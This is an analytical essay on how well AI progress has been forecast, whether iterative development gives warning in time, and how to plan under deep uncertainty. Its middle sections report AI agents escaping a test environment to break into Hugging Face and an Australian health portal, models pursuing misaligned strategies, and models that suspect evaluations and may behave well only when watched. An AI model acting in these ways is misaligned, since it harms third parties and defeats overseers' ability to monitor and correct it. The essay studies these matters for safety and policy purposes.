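Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. So these forecasters were not cautious about all technology, and adjusting all their forecasts toward faster progress would have made the climate ones worse.

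Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, but did not clearly beat extending the trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. For AI benchmarks, people who had extended the trend might have been less surprised.

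### Eighteen months of underestimates

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a more regular source of AI forecasts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), on 10 November 2025. About once a month, the institute puts new questions to 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, as well as to superforecasters and the public. Only a few of the questions have known answers so far.

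In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored some of the panel's forecasts and his own. In the table below, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a competitive programming test.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
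| Time horizon at 80 percent success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours reached months early |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI's progress than most of the panel, yet AI passed his FrontierMath figure for the end of 2026 a year early. He had not expected 97 percent until 2030. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. First, AI began improving faster in 2024, and he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misjudged how scores rise. On a steady trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, so a low score can become a high one quite suddenly.

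His record is less bad than the two worst figures suggest. In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he gave. If those were 80 percent ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. It is more worrying that superforecasters, experts and the public all erred in the same direction.

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The seven Millennium Prize problems were chosen in 2000, and each carries a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the result holds, AI did in less than two years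 what the median respondent expected to take about thirty. For the forecast to pass Fye and colleagues' test, AI would have had to solve the problem between about 2045 and 2063.

Todd himself had given such a solution a 7 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. By October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Leaders of AI companies were generally the only group to expect too much. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months. Their forecasts were still a fair guide to this period, despite their commercial interest in sounding optimistic.

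Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd had written that most of the economy would probably carry on "pretty much as normal for a while", and it did. These forecasters deserve some credit, especially those who also expected rapid technical progress. But the forecast was easy in one respect, because GDP rarely changes dramatically within eighteen months. Their success doesn't show that they can predict when the effects will become large.

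The misses show that most forecasters did not understand how quickly AI was improving, but not that people who expected AGI soon understood it, unless they were also right about the details. A forecast that is too slow is as much an error as one that is too fast, and a government that believes the slow one may prepare too late. Forecasters can also overcorrect for past mistakes. Todd says his only forecast that may prove too high is one of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026.

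### Technology and politics

Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo allow a broader comparison because they cover politics and culture as well as technology. He wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* alone in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) examined Kokotajlo's own review of that scenario and an independent one, and concluded that the technical predictions mostly came true while the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

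Kokotajlo predicted that programs that continue a text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then act as agents in teams. He also came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected a great surge of AI propaganda, and he now says it was smaller than he feared. He thought the internet would split into separate ideological worlds, such as one for a coalition of Christians, and it hasn't. He also says he was probably wrong about AI changing people's political views.

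Nardo finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*. By August 2026, events had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts Todd looked at. Its technical predictions are roughly on track, but it also predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026, and several Chinese developers still compete with one another. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company a yearly revenue rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

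Nardo thinks that AI forecasters had "alpha", an investor's word for doing better than the market, because they took straight lines on graphs seriously when other people found the results too strange to believe. Nardo expects that advantage to shrink because what happens next depends more and more on questions that nobody can answer by extending a line, such as whether the United States and China negotiate, and whether job losses lead to a populist backlash. As a further sign, Nardo notes that *What 2026 Looks Like* described a single future five years ahead, while *AI 2027*, written by a team over many months, looked only about two years ahead and still branched into two.

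The division is less clear than Nardo suggests. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would talk about their feelings and that companies would control what they said, which is at least partly cultural. He was also right that revenue by 2023 would cover training runs costing over $100 million. And a forecaster may include two endings because she has become more honest about her uncertainty, not because the future has become harder to predict. Two scenarios, largely by the same person, provide little evidence.

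Still, Nardo's conclusion fits the older evidence. Wise had found the effects of technology harder to predict than the technology itself, and Tetlock's specialists had no advantage in forecasting borders. AI forecasters have recently underestimated AI's capabilities, but Kokotajlo expected society to change more than it did. Someone who corrected for both errors would predict faster technical progress with slower social effects, at least for a few years. None of these forecasts tests whether that would still hold once AI could do most jobs.

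### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too. They are usually general models, such as Claude or ChatGPT, with added software that guides them through a long research process. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one such system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Using 212 sources, it produced an estimate of 7 percent in five minutes, at a cost of $8. A second system estimated 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent. Their agreement is encouraging, but they could all be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know before 2040.

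The economist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores on short-range questions from ForecastBench, an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Harford explains that a person would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 percent chance to each event on a list of events that all happened. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10.

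The comparison is not quite fair, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also cites a forecasting competition that supports the result, and concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions.

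Planners usually need conditional forecasts, such as how the risk of an AI accident would change if governments limited the size of training runs. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters, though a better test is under way.

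Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a policy would achieve. Suppose a system correctly forecasts that AI will turn out better if the United States and China sign an agreement. Countries that already trust each other are more likely to sign, and that trust might be the reason things go well. To isolate the agreement's effect, someone would have to compare worlds that differ only in whether the countries signed. The institute is trying this in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, where researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on as many times as they like to see the true range of outcomes. Nobody knows how well skill at the game would carry over to real governments.

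The systems are also poor at forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and within months AI seems to have solved one. Automated forecasts are cheap enough for people to ask thousands of questions, but asking more questions does not help much when the best human and AI forecasters make the same mistake about the subject.

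### Forecasts with nothing to score

No forecast of where advanced AI leads can be tested against the outcome yet. The organisers of the XPT looked for indirect evidence by checking whether people who were more accurate on short-range questions also held different views about long-term risks. Agreement among the best forecasters about the risk of human extinction would have been some evidence about who was right, but the correlations were close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that experts were more pessimistic about AI than superforecasters, and that neither side had changed the other's views much after four months of argument.

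Tetlock and colleagues had the same difficulty with nuclear war. In 1997 their nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11 percent that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the generalists gave 18 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse with the same knowledge and reasoning. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same chance, 40 and 42 percent, so knowing which group had the better record did not help narrow the estimate.

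More XPT questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.1 to 1, because both groups thought that result very likely. Either result would concern the timeline, and people could learn in 2030 that AGI exists and still have no better idea of what the world will be like in 2100.

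Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and a few decades of survival provide little evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 20 percent chance by 2100, another gives it 1 percent, and both spread the risk evenly over the years from now on. If people are still alive in 2050, their survival will favour the second forecaster by only about 1.07 to 1.

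## Whether step-by-step development gives warning in time

Developers can plan one step at a time without knowing what the world will be like in 2100, but they need to find their mistakes while they can still correct them. That requires people to notice when something goes wrong and be able to repair it. What they learn has to apply to the next system as well as the last one, and they have to respond faster than the technology changes.

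### How it worked for jet airliners

The British Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes to guard against every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, and the authorities withdrew the Comet's permission to fly.

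Investigators then put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens on every flight. The repeated stress weakened the metal, and it tore after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The manufacturer redesigned the fuselage, and a new version of the Comet was crossing the Atlantic by 1958.

All four conditions held in the end. Nobody could overlook a crashed airliner, and the authorities could ground every Comet at once. Metal fatigue works the same way in any aluminium fuselage, so other manufacturers could use the findings. The next version did not carry passengers for several years, which left ample time to apply the findings. But the January repairs failed because the engineers did not yet know which fault they had to fix.

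### Small steps and sudden abilities

Lessons from one AI system apply most easily to the next if the next is only slightly more capable, which is why OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on the assumption that progress will be gradual. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good test of that assumption. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills so dangerous that it gave selected organisations access first, so that they could secure important software.

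The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If a company had used the trend to predict when a model would reach Mythos Preview's level, and had planned to finish its defences six months before that date, they would have been ready about a month too late.

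That result mostly concerns exploiting known software flaws. Epoch AI found the gain in discovering flaws much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of model use for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

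Shah and colleagues said that step-by-step development could survive a few jumps as long as no single jump took a model from useless to reliable at a task. Mythos Preview came uncomfortably close to such a jump. According to Epoch AI, it could often turn a flaw into full control over what a program does, which earlier models could rarely do. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

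Smooth progress can produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose an attack takes twenty steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete the attack about 1 percent of the time, but at 95 percent per step it will complete the attack 36 percent of the time. Steady improvement on single steps would look like a leap to someone counting completed attacks. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, similarly thought that Claude Mythos was roughly on trend, given the time that had passed and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models, but that it had still crossed into dangerous territory.

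AI's broader record is also mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures of progress. On three of them, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a one-time jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth showed no acceleration. Where progress jumps and then speeds up, planners' extrapolations from the old trend become less accurate each month.

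Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is one of the better examples of step-by-step development working. The company measured a dangerous ability before general release and gave defenders a head start. But it could do so only because the danger came from what other people might do with the model. Holding back a release helps much less if the model itself causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

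### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when some of them escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and added that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

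Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had carried it out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, when its models were already exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Months before the breach, two employees had told executives they were worried about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out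 on time (The New York Times, quoted in Marcus, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Some people at OpenAI could see the danger, but this didn't help because the people in charge did not act on it.

The incident also exposes a gap in iterative deployment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally and ran with reduced safeguards. Public release lets millions of users discover what a model can do, but the public had no access to this one.

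OpenAI made repairs fairly quickly. It paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It also stopped its most advanced models from doing research work that could reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. According to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026), its largest planned training run of one important type was still on hold in late August. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, and most other internal uses (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

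It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has fixed the right problem. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. If that is correct, stronger barriers would not remove the cause. Researchers told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents. OpenAI may be in the same position as the Comet's engineers in March 1954, who had made many sensible changes but only partly understood the cause.

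METR, which measures time horizons, wants independent investigators to look for root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read complete records and interview staff. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour went away, which is the closest thing AI has to the water tank. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research was much narrower. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

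Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government portal for health insurance data in June. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not hear about it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident completely unacceptable. Both judgements are reasonable, because a developer can learn from a minor breach with little harm done, even if it is discovered late, but for three months the people responsible for the data could not check what had happened to it or warn anyone else.

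Supporters of step-by-step development can point out that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI published a long account, and that its monitoring is much better than it was. Critics can reply that a method based on learning from mistakes should not depend on the victim to discover them. The critics have the stronger case on whether developers notice their mistakes, and the supporters on how quickly they fix them. Neither side knows how OpenAI would have responded if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, doubts in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that people will get another warning this clear before it is too late.

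### How much changes while people respond

A two-week pause is short compared with the time that governments need. A measure that doubles every d months grows by a factor of

2^(24/d)

over a 24-month legislative cycle. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate it would grow about 11-fold in one cycle. If it doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold. Legislators who began work when AI could do five-hour tasks would finish, in the slower case, when it could do tasks of about 54 hours. In the faster case the tasks would take a person 320 hours, or eight working weeks.

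The same formula, with other periods in place of 24 months, gives the growth during the quicker responses of 2026.

| Response | Time taken | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in some training | 2 weeks | 1.05 times | 1.08 times |
| METR's study of Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.28 times | 1.55 times |
| Notice to the Australian government | about 3 months | 1.35 times | 1.68 times |
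| A legislative cycle | 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |

Developers can keep up at either rate if they act within weeks, but a law that names a particular level of capability may be out of date before it takes effect. A law that requires companies to report serious incidents within three days would stay useful much longer, because it doesn't depend on what the models can do.

METR's 11-week study, which ended in October, suggests that the faster rates deserve attention. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Doubling the speed of progress halves the doubling time and squares the growth factor over any fixed period, so a measure that would have grown about 11-fold in two years would grow about 116-fold.

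METR's estimate of the speed-up is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

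Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in this study, worked out what a doubled pace implies about AI's help to researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that some progress comes from computing power, which grows at its own rate. The rest, better algorithms, must therefore arrive perhaps two to three times as fast as before. In a simple model that gives researchers' work and computing power for experiments equal importance,

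algorithmic progress = √(work × computing power).

With the same computing power, three times the progress takes nine times the work. This gives a range of four to nine times, which Cotra raises to a guess of about ten because researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. On this account, the pace could slow down again if AI stopped getting better at research, but METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

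Anthropic had already set a threshold for this situation, which covers both observed and expected progress. In the first week of November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reported. On 10 November, in the filing that Zinner quotes, it told them that it had done so. Letting expected progress trigger the threshold is sensible, because a company that waits for an acceleration to show up in its data loses some of the time it needs to prepare. On a favourable reading, the threshold gave early warning, as intended.

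The months before November support a less favourable reading. In May METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration. In August Anthropic wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put the most likely figure just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

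If so, almost four months passed before the announcement. At double speed, that is about eight months of progress at the old rate. Most outsiders could not have given warning sooner. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only to someone who can count Anthropic's unreleased models.

Measurement also gets harder as the models improve. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that within two months METR had estimated 12 hours for a newly released model, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about two years of progress if the time horizon doubles every seven months. One reason the interval is so wide is that METR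 (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. With this much uncertainty, people will struggle to notice if progress speeds up.

### Irving's argument

Geoffrey Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he argues that people should not expect to settle the most basic disputes about AI's future and safety until it is too late to change course. They will therefore have to act without knowing who is right, and he thinks they should pause AI development now. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent.

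Irving uses the 50 percent figure to convey that several fundamental questions are still open, and does not claim it is precise. Open questions alone would not justify 50 percent any more than 5 percent, which was also the problem with Alexander's rule for total ignorance. But Irving's main point, that the decisive evidence will come too late, does not depend on which figure is right.

In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving says he thinks the companies' plans might work, but that nobody has compelling evidence they will keep working when systems go from human-level to superhuman. People can check much of what today's models do. For example, someone who speaks French can check an AI's French translations, and after a thousand good ones she has reason to trust the next. If the AI then translates into a language that nobody she knows can read, her evidence comes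 only from cases where she could catch its mistakes. The AI may behave the same way when she can't, but she hasn't tested that.

A similar problem has already appeared in safety tests, because models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose a badly aligned model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves a quarter of the time when it does not. If it never suspected a test, it would have almost no chance of passing 100 of them. If it suspected 96, it could fail only the other four, and its chance of passing all four would be 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. A hundred clean results would then be only about three times as likely from a well-aligned model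 as from this one.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave the same way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test at the time and misbehaved anyway, so tests can still uncover serious problems. Tests are better at uncovering problems than at showing that there are none, and a developer deciding whether to build the next model needs them to do both.

Irving's argument is also a problem for his own proposal, because if nothing people learn from weaker systems applies to superhuman ones, studying weaker systems during a pause will not produce the missing evidence. His answer is to support a much wider range of research, including theory. Unlike a record of good behaviour, a proof that a training method works would not have to be extrapolated from weaker systems. It could apply to a system of any ability as long as its assumptions still held, but researchers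 do not have such a proof.

He is more hopeful that people could respond in time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that agreement among fewer than ten people would probably be enough to slow AI down. If they agreed, this would take far less time than a legislative cycle.

### The developers' reply and how to check it

Developers can answer that the model in the July incident was running without its usual protections. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A known safeguard would have given a warning if the company had been using it, and that failure is much easier to fix than one nobody knows how to detect.

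This is good evidence about OpenAI's products, but less good about its next research model. If changing the software and instructions can alter a model's behaviour a hundredfold, good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Dangerous actions are also easier to recognise in the records of a known attack than among millions of ordinary actions.

The developers' best reply to the concern about speed is Google DeepMind's hope that AI will accelerate safety research too. But METR measured the acceleration on well-defined tasks, and much safety work is not well defined. Developers can tell at once from a test score whether a new training method has made a model better at programming, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a model would stay honest if it were much more intelligent.

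The next few generations of models should make it easier to judge who is right.

| Condition | Evidence for step-by-step development | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People notice errors | A developer's own monitoring catches the next serious incident, and the people affected hear within days | Outsiders discover it first, as Hugging Face did |
| They can repair them | Investigators find the cause, and the behaviour stays rare after developers remove it | The behaviour returns in a form that the new safeguards do not cover |
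| Lessons carry over | Researchers predict from one model how the next will misbehave, and are right | A model does well in tests and then behaves badly in use |
| People respond fast enough | Safeguards are ready before the model that needs them | Developers announce that they have passed a threshold months afterwards |

A year without any incidents could mean that the models behaved well or that nobody caught them misbehaving. Outside testers could help by secretly planting harmful actions and counting how many a company's monitoring finds. If two real incidents occurred in a year, monitoring that finds 90 percent of the planted actions would have a 1 percent chance of missing both, while monitoring that finds half would have a 25 percent chance. These figures hold only if real misbehaviour is as easy to spot as the planted kind, and a more capable model might be better at hiding it than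 the testers are.

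## How to plan when no forecast can be trusted

A government must decide how much to prepare for transformative AI without knowing when it will arrive or whether developers will get a warning first. It can wait for better evidence, but waiting has drawbacks too. Decision theorists have developed several rules for such cases, some of which don't require probabilities. A small example with invented losses shows how much the choice of rule matters.

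### Three plans and three futures

Suppose transformative AI may arrive soon, arrive later, or never arrive because progress levels off. The government can prepare fully now, wait, or prepare in stages, taking cheap measures now and expensive ones only when agreed triggers occur. Each loss below combines the cost of preparing with the harm from being unprepared, so lower is better.

| Plan | AI arrives soon | AI arrives later | Progress levels off | Worst loss | Worst regret |
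|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 20 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Prepare in stages | 40 | 22 | 8 | 40 | 20 |

A planner who wants the smallest worst loss will prepare fully, because she can then lose no more than 30. If she wants the smallest worst regret, she will prepare in stages. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurred. Full preparation has a worst regret of 30, because it loses 30 if progress levels off, when waiting would have lost nothing. The worst regret from staged preparation is 20, which is how much more it loses than full preparation if AI arrives soon.

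Neither rule needs a forecast, but each has a serious flaw. Suppose full preparation meant a loss of 39 points in every future. A planner who looked only at the worst loss would still choose it over staged preparation. Her loss would be 1 point smaller if AI arrived soon, but 17 points larger if it arrived later and 31 points larger if progress levelled off.

The trouble with regret is that it depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose the list also includes a crash programme that costs 5 if AI arrives soon, 60 if it arrives later and 70 if progress levels off. A planner minimising regret would not choose it, but its presence raises the worst regret of staged preparation from 20 to 35 and leaves that of full preparation at 30. She would then switch from staged to full preparation because of a plan she has rejected.

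With probabilities, she can calculate each plan's expected loss, but which plan is better depends on the probabilities she chooses. If she gives the three futures 50, 30 and 20 percent, full preparation has an expected loss of 23.5 and staged preparation 28.2. If she gives them 20, 40 and 40 percent, the losses are 26 and 20. Treating the futures as equally likely doesn't settle the choice, because the result changes with how she divides them. With three futures, staged preparation has a slightly lower expected loss. If she splits "soon" into "before the next election" and "just after it" and treats all four futures as equally likely, full preparation has the lower expected loss.

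She hardly needs a forecast to reject waiting, though. Waiting beats staged preparation only if progress is at least 69 percent likely to level off, and the figure rises to 88 percent if the alternative is an early arrival rather than a late one. The choice between full and staged preparation is where probabilities matter. Full preparation is better if

20 × P(soon) > 3 × P(later) + 22 × P(levels off).

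This always holds if the chance of an early arrival is more than about 52 percent, and never holds if that chance is less than 13 percent. Between those figures, the answer depends on how she divides the remaining probability. So she can work out how precise her forecast has to be before she makes it.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

The planner may know only that the right probabilities lie somewhere between the two sets above, a range philosophers call an imprecise probability. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for acting on such a range, which can lead to different choices. If she compares the plans by their highest expected loss anywhere in the range, she will prepare fully (26 against 28.2). If she compares them by their lowest expected loss, she will prepare in stages (20 against 23.5). A more permissive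 rule keeps any plan that is best somewhere in the range, which eliminates waiting but leaves her to choose between the other two.

When the evidence is thin, giving a range is more honest than giving a definite number, which the philosopher Isaac Levi thought could be "unwarranted and arbitrary". A range also separates conclusions that the evidence supports, such as not waiting, from those that depend on a guess.

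New evidence can settle the choice without narrowing the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the standard method, which is to update each probability in the range separately. Suppose the planner puts the probability of an early arrival between 20 and 50 percent, then sees a warning sign that is four times as likely if AI will arrive early as in either of the other futures. Her range moves to between 50 and 80 percent. It is as wide as before, but full preparation is now the better choice at every probability in it.

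But probability ranges can lead to foolish choices. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues against them with a pair of bets on the same event. One pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. The other pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, so anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But someone who thinks the event is between 10 and 80 percent likely, and judges each bet alone by its worst expected result, will refuse both.

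She could avoid this by considering the bets together, if she knew both were coming. Governments often don't know what they will have to decide next. Seamus Bradley, who favours ranges, applied them to climate policy in a thesis at the London School of Economics. His conclusions were largely negative, and he found that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

### Working backward from the plan

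The planner who asked how likely an early arrival would have to be was already using the central idea of robust decision making, a method developed at RAND. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with the usual procedure, in which people agree on a best estimate of the future and then choose the plan that suits it. If they can't agree on the estimate, they argue about projections instead of solutions. If they do agree, they may choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. Robust decision making starts with the plan:

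1. The people involved in the decision set out their goals, the plans they are considering and what they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, to see how each plan performs.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions in which a plan fails.
4. The decision-makers look for ways to fix those weaknesses, judge whether the fixes are worth the trouble, and test the improved plan in the same way.

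RAND used this method with a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency adopted a 25-year plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75 percent and of recycled water by 600 percent. The plan did not consider climate change. Two years later, analysts tested it in 200 scenarios. It failed in about 120 of them, meaning that its cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate.

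The analysts varied six conditions and found that the danger came from three of them together: at least 10 percent less rain, a smaller share of that rain soaking into the ground, and climate change affecting imported water more than the agency expected. They then tested a version in which the agency would take the same first steps, compare projected supply and demand every five years, and act if the gap grew too large. The number of failures fell to about 30. The agency chose this version and added some recycling and storage at the start, which reduced the failures to 25. Another plan would have prevented nearly all of them but was harder to carry out.

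The agency could see from the 200 cases what would make its plan fail and how much it would gain by checking. The cases covered a range of assumptions, so the 120 failures do not mean that the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing. Even customers who doubted climate change supported the new plan.

RAND's other example depended on what a future Congress would do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks, and in 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the programme. Two government agencies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They could not model Congress's response to an attack, so they assumed it would give uninsured property owners nothing. RAND's analysts varied 17 quantities, including how much Congress would give these owners, and found that the programme, which Congress did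 renew, saved money under nearly every other assumption about that amount.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making for AI. It argues that companies' capability thresholds control what one company releases but do little to help the whole industry adapt when its assumptions fail. The second step is hard to apply to AI because nobody has a model of how AI will affect the world that is comparable to engineers' knowledge of how rain, groundwater and demand combine to produce a shortage. Analysts could run several rival models, but these might all leave out the same factor.

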